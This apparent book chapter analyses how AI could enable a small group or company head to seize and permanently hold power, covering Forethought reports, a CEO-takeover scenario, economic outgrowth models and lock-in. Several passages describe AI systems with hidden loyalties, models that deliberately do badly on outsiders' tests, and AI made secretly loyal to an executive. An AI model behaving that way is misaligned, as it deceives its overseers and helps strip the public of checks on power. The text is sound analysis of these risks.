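The premise about whom the systems serve is the least familiar, and the report divides it into three risk factors. The simplest is that AI systems might be openly loyal to the head of an institution. A head of state who is also commander-in-chief has a respectable reason to want military robots to obey him. Developers might train the robots to follow both the law and the commander without settling which comes first. A better rule is hard to write, because a robot that refuses whenever the law is unclear may be useless in a war, and one that accepts its commander's view of the law will obey an unlawful order if he calls it lawful. In a crisis, a government might deploy the robots before anyone solves this problem.

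AI systems might also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while working for somebody else. Forethought thinks the most likely beneficiary is a senior executive at a leading AI company. Once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, a hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next and eventually reach systems that the army buys.

Researchers have built simple demonstrations of AI systems that conceal their aims. But according to the report, such deception was basic and easy to discover in 2025, and it would have been very difficult to put a hidden loyalty into a prominent system without anybody noticing. Whether this becomes practical depends on whether concealment improves faster than detection, which nobody knows yet.

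A few people might have exclusive access to the most capable systems. This could help them take control even if the army had no robots, because they would have far better strategic advice and cyber capabilities than anyone who might stop them. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and will probably restrict access further as models become more dangerous. Fewer employees will need access if AI does the research, but an executive or a president could still insist on having it.

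A head of state could exploit open loyalty by using his lawful command of the army to take control of capital and research. Someone exploiting hidden loyalty would more naturally start in a laboratory and reach the army last. Someone with exclusive access could start in either place. The risk factors also make one another more likely. For example, an executive whose AI staff openly answer to him could have them build systems that secretly answer to him, and those systems could help him more than they help anyone else.

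In one of the report's illustrative stories, the US government centralises AI development under a single official to protect national security. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer to him, and eventually he, rather than the president, controls the army. A government that merges its laboratories to keep AI away from the wrong people is also choosing who will control it.

Any one of the three risk factors would be enough for the argument, so a critic has to find fault with all three or with a premise they share. The best premise to challenge is probably that the plotters' systems are better than everyone else's. Forethought accepts that a small group would still find it hard to take over a country if many people had equally capable systems, because those people could keep one another in check. The report also proposes safeguards that would make several of the premises less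 likely to hold if a government adopted them early.

### The company head who takes over

In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a committee keeps control of AI. The AI Futures Project, which published that scenario, later published a variation in which one man controls the committee. Alex Kastner wrote the variation, *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, in October 2025. It keeps the invented company OpenBrain and the dates used in *AI 2027*.

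OpenBrain's chief executive fears that the government will push him aside once it understands what his company is building. In August 2027 he secretly has the company's AI made loyal to him. The president then creates an oversight committee, and the executive loses most of his formal power, but the committee relies on AI that is already loyal to him. The government merges the rival American projects into OpenBrain, and the army comes to depend on OpenBrain's AI. He never needs to stage a visible coup. By the end he resembles a Japanese shogun, who governed while the emperor kept the title, and foreign diplomats settle matters with him before they meet the president.

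Kastner states the assumptions behind the story:

- Developers can give AI systems the goals they intend.
- It is harder to check which goals a system has, so nobody catches the plot in time.
- One company and one country have a commanding lead.
- The head of that company wants power enough to take it.

Kastner notes that the first two are in tension. If inspectors cannot tell what a system wants, the executive cannot easily tell either. An executive whose AI obeys him looks the same from outside as one whose AI is using him until it no longer needs him. Kastner hopes this uncertainty might deter people from trying to take control.

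The AI Futures Project's team estimated a 2 to 20 per cent chance that the head of a company uses AI to become dictator, assuming AI itself does not take over. If the chance of an AI takeover were 30 per cent, the overall range would be 1.4 to 14 per cent. The range would be higher if it included small groups. These are guesses by people who had thought hard about one scenario, and the highest is ten times the lowest, so they show little more than that the team takes the possibility seriously.

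Kastner gives reasons for the lower end. He thinks an appropriately concerned government should be able to stop insiders from making AI loyal to themselves, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing AI from developing bad goals of its own. If developers could prevent such goals only during a slowdown that the government coordinated, officials would be watching the companies closely, and a plot would be less likely to succeed.

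A commenter on the version posted to the forum LessWrong doubted that anyone could shift so much power without the losers noticing. They suspected the AI would have to do fairly blatant things and then organise a huge cover-up. The reply was that the story's AI is superhuman at politics. That makes the story consistent, but we can learn little from it about systems below that level. Noticing is also not enough to stop a takeover. In the story, rival executives suspect OpenBrain's head, but the government attributes their complaints to envy.

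### Outgrowing everyone else

A group that had taken over one country would still face the others. It might overpower them with new weapons or wait for its economy to outgrow theirs. Davidson examines the slower route in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025).

Suppose a country produces a share x of world output. The ratio x/(1 − x) compares its output with that of all other countries combined. If its economy grows at a yearly rate g and the rest of the world's at a rate h, the ratio is multiplied every year by:

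(1 + g)/(1 + h)

A leader with 25 per cent of world output, roughly the share of the United States at market exchange rates, produces a third as much as the rest of the world combined. To reach 99 per cent, it would have to produce 99 times as much as the rest, so the ratio would have to grow by a factor of 297. If the leader grows at 30 per cent a year and the rest at 3 per cent, the ratio grows by a factor of about 1.26 a year (1.30/1.03), and reaching 99 per cent takes about 24 years. If the leader grows at 10 per cent, it takes about 87 years.

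| Yearly growth, leader against the rest | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Years to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% against 3% | 5 | 14 | 24 |
| 10% against 3% | 17 | 50 | 87 |
| 30% against 20% | 14 | 41 | 71 |

The starting share makes little difference. Starting from 15 per cent, roughly the American share at purchasing power parity, adds less than three years to the fastest case. The size and duration of the gap between the growth rates matter much more. If the gap between 30 and 3 per cent closed after five years, the leader's share would stop rising at about 52 per cent.

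Over the 24 years, the leader's economy would grow about 600-fold while everybody else's would roughly double, so other countries would not have to become poorer. This route interests Davidson partly because the leader could come to dominate without attacking anyone.

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines "explosive" growth as world output growing by at least 30 per cent a year, a rate no large economy has come close to sustaining over decades. The case for it is that AI could let an economy turn output into more workers, by building chips and robots, and those workers would produce more output. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect this to speed up growth much. A 2023 review of the arguments, *Explosive growth from AI automation*, concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that high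 confidence was not justified.

Even if growth did become explosive, other countries might have it too. Under ordinary exponential growth, countries growing at the same rate keep the same shares for ever. Davidson therefore relies on superexponential growth, in which the growth rate itself rises. In his simplified model, a country's output Y after t years is:

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the country's starting output and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is kY, so an economy twice the size grows twice as fast. Suppose one economy starts at size 1, growing at 3 per cent a year, and another starts at size 0.5, growing at 1.5 per cent. After 30 years the first has grown to 10 and the second to about 0.9. The first economy's lead has widened from two to one to about eleven to one. By then it is growing at 30 per cent a year and the second at under 3 per cent, much like the fastest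 case in the table.

The model cannot be right for long, because it implies that the first economy would become infinitely large after 33 years. It also treats each country as if it used only its own resources.

### Trade and imitation

Once countries trade, the bigger trading bloc grows faster. A country with 25 per cent of world output could not outgrow the other 75 per cent if the other countries traded freely with one another and had the same technology. Davidson concludes that the argument works only if the leader has more than half of world output.

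He thinks the United States could come to produce more than half of the world's output. Britain's share of the world economy rose about eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. (Multiplying the ratio of US output to the rest of the world's by eight gives 73 per cent.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

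A country with more than half of world output would still depend on foreign suppliers for some goods, such as advanced chips, which no country can make alone. Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third. Growing at 30 per cent a year, the leader would recover in a little over four years, so it might accept the loss, or threaten to cut off trade to get better terms. This assumes that it could keep growing at that rate without its foreign suppliers.

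The objection that worries Davidson most is that a leading country has to discover new technologies, while other countries can copy them. Copying is partly how Japan and later China grew so fast in the twentieth century. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. In the table, raising the rest of the world's growth from 3 to 20 per cent nearly triples the time the leader needs to reach 99 per cent.

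The leading country's own companies would probably spread the technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so an American company with superhuman AI would earn a lot by selling its services to foreign firms such as German manufacturers, and the new machines would be built in Germany. A government that wanted its economy to outgrow the rest of the world's would have to stop such sales, which would make its own citizens poorer and hand customers to Chinese competitors.

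A democracy would find this hard to do, but a small group that had already seized the country might not, since it could overrule the companies and would care more about dominance than about consumers. A coup would therefore make outgrowing the world more likely. Davidson thinks the other plausible route is for a bloc of allies to extend today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian states. But several governments would share control of such a bloc, so it would be further from a single authority.

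A commenter on the LessWrong version of the piece thought imitation would decline anyway. If AI replaced a company's researchers, no human employee would know anything worth stealing, and it would be easier to stop AI systems from leaking secrets. A small country with a head start of years, or perhaps only months, could then outgrow the rest, provided nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. The argument is stronger for software than for machines, because a buyer can take a robot apart and copy it.

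Members of a winning bloc would also have to worry about one another. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25, and everyone can see this in advance. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology might hold a bloc together and that a single country's government could forbid its regions to break away.

Davidson thinks it unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that one company could take such control. The company would need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more than half of the world's physical capital, which he puts at about $400 trillion. If it started with $1 trillion of machines that could double their number every month, it would have $512 trillion nine months later. He originally expected a doubling to take about a year. At that rate, the same growth would take nearly nine years, and competitors would have time to catch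 up. He later decided that faster doubling was more plausible, because AI might improve a great deal before the company began building.

### Physical limits and resistance

An economy that grew 600-fold would need many mines, power stations and factories. Waste heat would probably not stop this growth at first. The United States now uses about 3 terawatts of power, and 600 times as much would equal about 1 per cent of the sunlight that reaches Earth. But if the economy kept growing at 30 per cent a year and energy use kept pace, its energy use would equal half the sunlight that reaches Earth about fifteen years later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that fusion power on that scale would warm the planet by tens of degrees.

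Other limits would apply sooner. Regulators could slow construction, and some research needs experiments, such as drug trials, that more thinking can't speed up. *Explosive growth from AI automation* leaves open how much these limits would matter. But they would stop the leader from pulling ahead only if they slowed it more than its rivals.

Rivals might also use force. Davidson deliberately leaves military intervention out of his analysis, which is reasonable for an economic argument, but other governments would probably think about it first. In the fastest case in the table, they could see the leader's share pass half of world output within five years, and a country that expects to be helpless in ten years has a reason to fight now.

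A large share of world output does not guarantee power over other countries. Russia produces only about 2 per cent of world output, but its nuclear weapons still deter much richer countries. A leader with 99 per cent of the world economy would not command the remaining countries' armies unless it could defend itself against such weapons. A large enough lead in research might eventually provide that defence, but economic growth alone would not.

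### The claimed first-mover advantage in space

If Earth's resources limit growth, a technological leader might look for more elsewhere. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so whoever collected even a small part of the rest would have vastly more than everyone on Earth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares this with the expansion of Russia, whose territory grew about 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours. Russia kept most of the land long after it had lost that advantage.

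Davidson distinguishes two ways a country with a technological lead could gain from new resources. The first is to take more than its share by being first. The second could work even if the resources were divided in proportion to output. A country with 60 per cent of world output would then take 60 per cent of the new resources, which would leave its share unchanged. But if the country was only temporarily that far ahead, it would keep those resources after the others had caught up in technology.

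*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the boldest argument that being first would bring more than a proportional share. Its example is a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The collectors would supply the energy to make more collectors, so a small head start would grow. In the post's model, the first mover's equipment multiplies about 80-fold in four years, so a rival who began four years later would have to spend $40 billion to match the first mover's $500 million.

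That result depends almost entirely on how quickly the equipment doubles. Growing 80-fold in four years means doubling about every seven and a half months. If doubling took five years, the equipment would grow only 1.7-fold during a four-year head start, and a determined rival could make up the difference by spending more. Both doubling times are guesses, because nobody has built a machine that reproduces itself in space.

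Commenters raised other doubts. One thought that anyone who could build self-reproducing industry in space could also build it on Earth, where every rival would be racing to expand, so nobody would stay idle for the year needed to gain a decisive lead. Another compared the gap between today's space technology and the proposed machines to the gap between a medieval blacksmith and a modern battery factory. A third suspected that faster growth on Earth would decide the outcome before anyone reached space.

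It is also unclear whether a first mover could keep what it took. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that whole star systems would be easier to defend than to attack, because an invader would have to cross an enormous distance. Closer to Earth, RAND, an American research organisation that advises the military, describes a perception that attackers have the advantage in space. It also criticises planners for discussing a first-mover advantage without defining "first mover". The two views are compatible, but a group would have to survive the contest near Earth before it could benefit from the easier defence of another star system.

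A first mover might instead try to stop everyone else from launching into space. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) finds that orbital debris is unlikely to achieve this. Even on a pessimistic estimate, debris from accidental, runaway collisions would raise the cost of a successful launch by only about 28 per cent. According to the note, deliberate attempts are somewhat more worrying, but shielding would probably help and other countries would probably resist. Its author later wrote on LessWrong that the issue seemed much less important than it had at first, though there might be better ways to block launches. The note does not settle how long a head start a first mover would need.

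Law could also change the outcome. American law already allows companies to mine asteroids. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that if international law clearly banned exclusive claims, other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could. Countries could agree on a treaty more easily before anyone knew who would be first.

### Do AI leads last?

Both the coup argument and the outgrowth argument depend on somebody getting ahead in AI and staying there. In April 2025 Forethought pointed out that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. This shows that few companies were competing at the top, but not that any of them could stay there.

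Forethought gives several reasons to expect longer leads. One estimate it cites put the cost of the largest training run at over a billion dollars by the start of 2027, which few organisations can pay. A leading company could also buy more chips, lobby for restrictions on its competitors or sabotage them. But competitors can learn a lot from a leader's products. Davidson notes that OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model that does better when it has more computing power to reason with, was enough to make similar systems much easier to build. Companies that sell access to a model also give others a chance to train their own models on its answers.

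Public rankings are an imperfect guide to which company is ahead. The Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, scores models rather than companies. When the leading company replaces its own best model, the index has a new leader even though the same company is still ahead. Counting new leaders would therefore overstate how often companies overtake one another.

At the pace of early 2025, a short lead gave a fairly small advantage. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated that larger training runs, better algorithms and improvements made after training together had the same effect as multiplying the computing power behind the best models more than 30-fold a year. At that rate, a three-month lead is equivalent to having a little over twice the computing power. By the same measure, OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-4, released about four years apart, differed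 by a factor of nearly ten million.

A lead of a few months might matter far more if AI began to speed up its own development. Suppose one company is three months ahead of its rival when its AI makes research ten times faster. The rival gets the same boost three months later, so it is still three months behind, but by then the leader has made as much progress as would previously have taken 30 months. In Kastner's story, OpenBrain's lead is only three to six months. To take control, the leader would have to do something irreversible in that time.

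The tenfold figure is only an example, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the paper estimates that the total amount of thinking AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast. Once AI contributed as much as people do, total research effort would grow much faster. The paper acknowledges that progress would speed up less where research needs slow or expensive experiments. Training a large AI model is expensive, so AI research might speed up less than the number of AI systems doing research suggests.

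Public rankings also leave out systems that companies have not released, so a company's best public score is only a minimum for what its leaders can use. Forethought pointed out in 2025 that companies did not have to disclose what their internal models could do, and that a model with a hidden loyalty could deliberately do badly on outsiders' tests. A company slightly ahead on a public ranking could therefore be much further ahead in practice, especially if its leaders had exclusive access to its best systems.

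## Could its rule become permanent?

A group that took power during a short technological lead would still have to keep it once the lead had gone. Autocrats have usually lost power in one of these ways:

- The leader dies and the successors change course, as they did in Spain after Francisco Franco's death in 1975.
- Insiders remove the leader, as Khrushchev's colleagues did in 1964.
- The public revolts, as Iranians did against the Shah in 1979.
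- A foreign army wins a war against the regime, as the Allies did against Hitler's.
- The economy fails. Indonesia's President Suharto resigned in 1998 during a financial crisis.
- The rulers' own beliefs change, and they stop using the force that kept them in office. This happened to much of the Soviet leadership in the late 1980s.

When economic failure or changing beliefs bring down a ruler, they usually do so by giving officers or crowds a reason to act, or the ruler a reason to stop resisting.

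### How autocrats lose power

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik examined 303 autocrats who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders, such as army officers and ministers, removed 205 of them, or 68 per cent. Popular uprisings removed 32, public pressure for democracy 30, assassins 20 and foreign intervention 16. About a third of all autocrats in the period left in other ways, such as dying of natural causes, so insiders removed a little under half of all autocrats. The people an autocrat relies on to run the state have been the greatest danger to him, and AI might replace them.

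How long a regime lasts depends partly on who runs it. The political scientist Barbara Geddes found in 1999 that military regimes since 1946 had lasted about nine years on average, regimes built around one strongman about 15, and single-party regimes about 23. She argued that officers would often rather return to barracks than split the army, whereas rival factions in a ruling party do better by staying together. She left out monarchies, which have been among the most durable autocracies, and regimes that lasted less than three years. Some of the longest-lived party states, such as China, had not ended by then, so her single-party average understates how long party rule can last.

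People may still live under autocracy after their ruler falls. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) traced 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 and found that about half of all regime changes replaced one autocracy with another. People under a single authority might likewise see several rulers replaced without ever being able to dismiss one themselves.

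### Caplan on succession

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the worst regimes of the twentieth century could have lasted much longer. He makes the case in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He defines a totalitarian regime as one that tries to remake human behaviour, using an official ideology, a single party, police terror, and control of the armed forces, communications and the economy. Such a regime is close to a single authority, although a single authority need not try to remake anyone's behaviour.

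Only military defeat ended Nazi rule. Caplan says Hitler faced no serious internal opposition once he was dictator. This is a little too strong, since German officers nearly killed him with a bomb in July 1944. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died. They kept a firm hold on power while millions starved, and reform came later, when conditions were better. Caplan concludes that these systems changed because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain them, not because the systems had become unsustainable.

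Succession was the weak point of past totalitarian regimes. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let Chinese farmers work largely for themselves after Mao died. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the Soviet Union could have survived the 1980s if the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, had considered only hardliners for the leadership instead of choosing Gorbachev.

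He thinks the heirs moderated mainly because they could see other countries. Senior officials travelled, noticed that foreigners were richer and happier, and lost faith in their own system. A regime could cut itself off, as North Korea has done, but it would then learn little from the rest of the world and fall behind. Eventually its neighbours could remove it at little risk to themselves. So a totalitarian regime has to choose between exposing its future leaders to foreign examples and becoming dangerously weak.

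A totalitarian world government would have no neighbours to envy or fear, so it could stagnate safely. Caplan adds that stagnation might even help, because avoiding all change is easier for a ruler than working out which changes are dangerous. A world divided among a few totalitarian states would be nearly as stable, as long as none of them liberalised and made the others look bad.

Caplan expects better surveillance to make little difference, since jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to suppress dissent in the later Soviet Union. He worries more about technologies that would help with succession. Brain scans or genetic tests might keep secret sceptics out of the party, and life extension might remove the leader's need for an heir.

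Caplan acknowledges that his evidence is thin, and he counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one observation. In *When Dictators Die* (2016), Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz looked at 79 autocrats who died in office and found that the regime survived in about nine cases out of ten. Caplan's claim is about how harshly the heirs govern, so this finding doesn't contradict it, but it does limit what his argument can show about a single authority. Succession made the Chinese Communist Party much less brutal after Mao died in 1976, but fifty years later nobody outside the party can remove it.

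### Caplan's 5 per cent

Caplan gives a 5 per cent probability that a totalitarian world government will arise "during the next 1000 years and last for a 1000 years or more". He calls this his "unconditional probability", meaning the one he holds given everything he knows, and admits that it involves guesswork. In a 2008 post on Econlib, he suggested that such a government was probably more likely than most people think.

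He also gives the probability under various conditions:

| If this happens | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents decide how to use it | 3% |
| The same screening arrives, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

Political unification matters far more than genetic screening in these estimates. They also imply that he puts the chance of only one country remaining at no more than 20 per cent, because 25 per cent of 20 per cent already equals his total estimate of 5 per cent.

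Bostrom suggested to Caplan in correspondence that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one. Caplan, writing in 2008, replied that any world government would begin democratically but might later decay, with no free country left outside it. Bostrom had also argued, in *What is a Singleton?*, that a breakthrough in a field such as AI might let one country subjugate the rest. Caplan answered that nobody was likely to keep a monopoly on such a breakthrough long enough to reorganise world politics. This second reply is a claim about how fast technology spreads, which the growth of AI could prove right or wrong.

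### Why the last risks matter most

Caplan's argument concerns one or two of the risks an autocracy faces. To see what removing a risk would achieve, suppose that a regime has the same chance of collapse, p, every year. Its chance of surviving t years is (1 − p)^t. Its half-life, the time after which it has an even chance of having fallen, is:

ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p)

Suppose a regime's yearly risks are 0.8 per cent from insiders, 0.5 from succession, 0.4 from revolt and economic failure, 0.3 from foreign defeat, and 0.1 from unforeseen events. They add up to 2.1 per cent. These figures are invented, and the total is low for a regime, since an average life of 23 years corresponds to a yearly risk of about 4 per cent.

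| Risks that remain | Yearly total | Half-life | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 2.1% | 33 years | 1 in 1.6 billion |
| All except insiders | 1.3% | 53 years | 1 in 480,000 |
| Revolt, economic failure, foreign defeat, unforeseen events | 0.8% | 86 years | 1 in 3,100 |
| Foreign defeat and unforeseen events | 0.4% | 173 years | 1.8% |
| Unforeseen events | 0.1% | 693 years | 37% |

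Removing the threat from insiders, the largest risk, adds only 20 years to the regime's half-life, while removing the threat of foreign defeat after the other risks are gone adds 520 years. Whether a regime lasts very long therefore depends on the risks it cannot remove, even if they are too small to notice in a human lifetime. Making the leader immortal or the army obedient would not extend its rule much while foreign enemies remained.

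Caplan's 25 per cent estimate looks high by this standard. A world government with a 25 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years would have a yearly risk of collapse of about 0.14 per cent, around a thirtieth of the risk that Geddes's average implies for single-party regimes.

But nobody knows the remaining risk, and this uncertainty makes very long rule more likely than it would seem from a single best guess. If the yearly risk of the regime ending is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1 per cent, the regime has an 18 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years, almost entirely because the lower figure might be right. If the risk were known to be 0.55 per cent, the average of the two, the chance would be only 0.4 per cent.

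### How AI could remove the other risks

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that an institution could remove nearly all of these risks. The paper defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It does not assume superintelligence.

The argument that such rule could become permanent begins with preserving the founders' goals. A founder can write a constitution, but after he dies nobody can ask him how it applies to a problem he never imagined. If engineers could copy a human mind into a computer, later officials could ask the copy. If copying proved impossible, the founders could spend years explaining their aims to an AI system and then store it for those officials to consult. The philosopher William MacAskill compares this to raising the ghosts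 of Madison and Hamilton instead of leaving the Supreme Court to interpret the Constitution.

The stored mind must also survive. Computers can keep several copies and go by the majority when they differ. If each copy independently has a 1 per cent chance of corruption, the majority of three will be corrupt about 0.03 per cent of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001 per cent. If the institution keeps copies on several continents, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all. Finnveden and his co-authors cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance this century of causing human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. If that were the only risk left, and it stayed constant, the institution would have an even chance of lasting about 690,000 years. They expect an AI civilisation to do better, because it could run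 on nuclear power if dust from an asteroid impact blocked out the sun.

An institution that governs a changing world has to keep learning, and a mind can change as it learns even if the original is stored accurately. The proposed solution is to consult several fresh copies of the original on important decisions, telling them only what they need to know and presenting the evidence to them in different orders. Systems with less experience would supervise those with more. If a topic kept making the copies disagree or doubt the founders' principles, the institution could forbid them to think about it.

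Finally, AI systems would replace the soldiers, police and officials. That would leave no insiders like those who carried out 68 per cent of the removals Svolik counted, and no army for a public revolt to win over. Automation is dangerous in the short run because it removes people who could refuse orders, and the same loss would continue indefinitely. Ageing seems to matter less. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions an unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age, presumably because someone else would overthrow most of them first.

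Finnveden and his co-authors consider assigning an AI system to watch every person. They estimate that, at 2022 prices, hardware with about as much processing power as a human brain would rent for $10 an hour. Watching 8 billion people would then cost about $700 trillion a year, around six times the output of the world economy. They note that the price of computation has fallen between 6- and 300-fold per decade in the past. After two decades at the slowest of those rates, the annual cost would be about $19 trillion. They don't think surveillance on this scale would be necessary, because an institution that already dominated the world would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space.

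### Possible is not the same as likely

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution of this kind and let it defend itself, it could pursue its goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They are confident that it could store its goals and defend itself against outsiders, but less sure that AI systems would stay faithful. Leaving aside the chance of meeting aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years.

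They do not claim that anyone will build such an institution. They accept that perhaps almost nobody would want one that its own founders could not later change, and that most people might reach similar views about what is good after enough thought. They also assume that the dominant institution is already in place, and do not discuss how likely a group is to win that position, which was the hard part for the councils and company heads in the earlier scenarios.

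There are some reasons to expect attempts at permanent rule. People with power usually want some things to stay as they are, and a society made rich by AI could afford to make sure they do. Groups that distrust one another could jointly design an AI system to enforce a compromise. If AI sped up politics and war, rulers might also need far more stable institutions just to live out their natural lives.

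Another argument for permanence is that if society has a fixed chance every year of entering a state that nobody can leave, it will enter one eventually. At 0.1 per cent a year, it would have an even chance of doing so within 693 years. But the argument applies equally to a permanent democracy, a permanent balance between rivals or human extinction, so it gives no particular reason to expect a single authority.

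Even people sympathetic to these arguments regard them as uncertain. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "Most Important Century"*, published on Cold Takes, he identified lock-in as the weak point in his case and asked how much of his argument would survive if advanced AI transformed the world but left billions of years of unpredictable change ahead.

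### Persistent path-dependence

MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) comes closer to a claim about likelihood. The title refers to effects that could easily have turned out differently, last for a good part of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably make the future better or worse. He prefers the term to "lock-in", which implies a state that nobody can escape and so leaves out rulers who could change everything but never do.

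Whether a single authority's rule counts as locked in depends on the definition. Finnveden and his co-authors say that a feature of the world is locked in once there is much less uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run, even if the feature has not yet appeared. *What is lock-in?*, a collection of definitions, includes an earlier one from Riedel, in which values are locked in if an AGI singleton holds them and they never change. A dictator who might change his mind in 300 years would not meet Riedel's definition, but that would make little difference to the people living under him, who could neither contest nor reverse his rule.

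Several of MacAskill's mechanisms would affect the population as well as the ruler. He imagines a Stalin who could train AI systems to imitate him and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. He also expects that most future minds will be AI systems whose preferences somebody has chosen. A dictator could design subjects who approved of him and had no private doubts about his right to rule, so he would not need to spy on them.

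MacAskill also explains why a regime would not need all this technology at the start. If the leaders of a world government could secure their power for 10 years, they could use that time to develop ways of keeping it for another 20, use those 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Longer stages alone would not make the leaders' rule permanent. If they had a 90 per cent chance of getting through each stage, they would have a 48 per cent chance of completing seven, which would take 1,270 years. Their chance of lasting for ever would still be zero, because every stage would carry the same 10 per cent risk. If the risk instead halved at each stage, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5, they would have about an 81 per cent chance of never falling. The leaders would therefore have to keep finding new ways to reduce the risk, and past autocracies give little evidence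 that anyone can do this for long.

MacAskill thinks it fairly likely that somebody will gain extensive control over the long-run future this century and try to use it, though he is not confident that the events he describes will happen. He expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century. He thinks most of that fall would come from causes other than human extinction or AI taking over. The estimate includes good outcomes that last, such as a constitution that protects people's rights, and even a world dictator might later give up power, so it is not a one in three chance of permanent dictatorship.

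### Would the rulers stay united?

If several people ruled together, they would first have to agree on what to make permanent. They would have reason to be careful, because a bad compromise could bind them for ever, and each might hope to exclude the others before they agreed. Every member of the group would also be an insider, and insiders have removed most of the autocrats who fell by unconstitutional means.

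An AI system that enforced their agreement might solve part of this problem. If every member could inspect the system and confirm that it would follow the terms, none would need to trust the others' promises. But the inspection would have to be reliable, and the members would be most tempted to cheat while building the system. They would also have to give up power to it, which ambitious people may be reluctant to do.

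Finnveden and his co-authors point out that copies of one ruler could still come into conflict, because human goals are partly about oneself and each copy would pursue its own happiness. Copies of Stalin, for example, might be especially dangerous to one another. Copies would be safer for the regime if they cared more about a shared cause than about themselves, and a designer might find that easier to achieve with a new AI system than with a copy of a tyrant.

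### Would they want to continue?

The Soviet example suggests that a regime can end because the people running it no longer support what it does. An immortal ruler removes the risk that an heir will reform the system, but he has much longer to reconsider it himself. If he had a 0.1 per cent chance of changing his mind each year, his rule would have a half-life of 693 years even if nothing else could threaten it.

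MacAskill gives reasons to expect less reform than this. A world dictator would never have to hear an opposing argument, and people who seize such power are more likely than average to be narcissists or sadists. People may also become able to edit their own beliefs, and a zealot could then make himself incapable of doubt. But few rulers have wanted to limit their own future choices. A ruler who values his freedom of action would probably keep the ability to change his mind, and his successors or colleagues could try to persuade him to use it.

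### Errors, inventions and changing meanings

Nobody yet knows how to make an advanced AI system reliably pursue a chosen goal. Finnveden and his co-authors think a dominant institution would face an easier version of this problem than today's developers do. It would need only human-level systems, and it could take its time and spend heavily on inspection because it could ban every competing system. If the problem still proved too hard, they think the likely result would be rule by misaligned AI rather than a return to ordinary politics. That would end the human authority's rule without putting much of a check on power.

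A majority vote among copies of an AI system catches errors from a damaged disk, but the copies would tend to make the same mistakes and obey the same unlawful orders. Giving them different histories would help, but would also make them less alike. Finnveden and his co-authors are most uncertain about computer security, because in a highly centralised world one successful attack might spread everywhere. A security flaw could go unnoticed for centuries and then end the regime, even if the chance of that were only 0.1 per cent.

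New technology has undermined old orders before. The printing press helped to spread Protestantism, and Japan's rulers had almost eliminated guns when an American fleet arrived in 1853. A single authority that controlled research could slow or stop invention, or it could discover nearly everything there is to discover, after which no invention could surprise it. But the second course would expose it to many surprises along the way, and an authority that stopped research early might not recognise a dangerous discovery made in secret. The panel behind the 1946 plan for atomic energy gave its proposed authority laboratories for that reason. Stagnation would also leave the authority unable to escape a dying planet, though that would not matter for hundreds of millions of years.

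Goals are difficult to specify because the words in them change meaning. Suppose a founder orders an AI system to make sure that "the people" choose the government. A thousand years later there are billions of digital minds, some of them copies of one another. The system has to decide whether a thousand identical copies get a thousand votes or one, and the founder's stored mind may give different answers depending on how somebody explains the situation. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that the institution could settle on any answer that is not disastrous and then avoid the question. The government would survive, but the founder might not recognise it.

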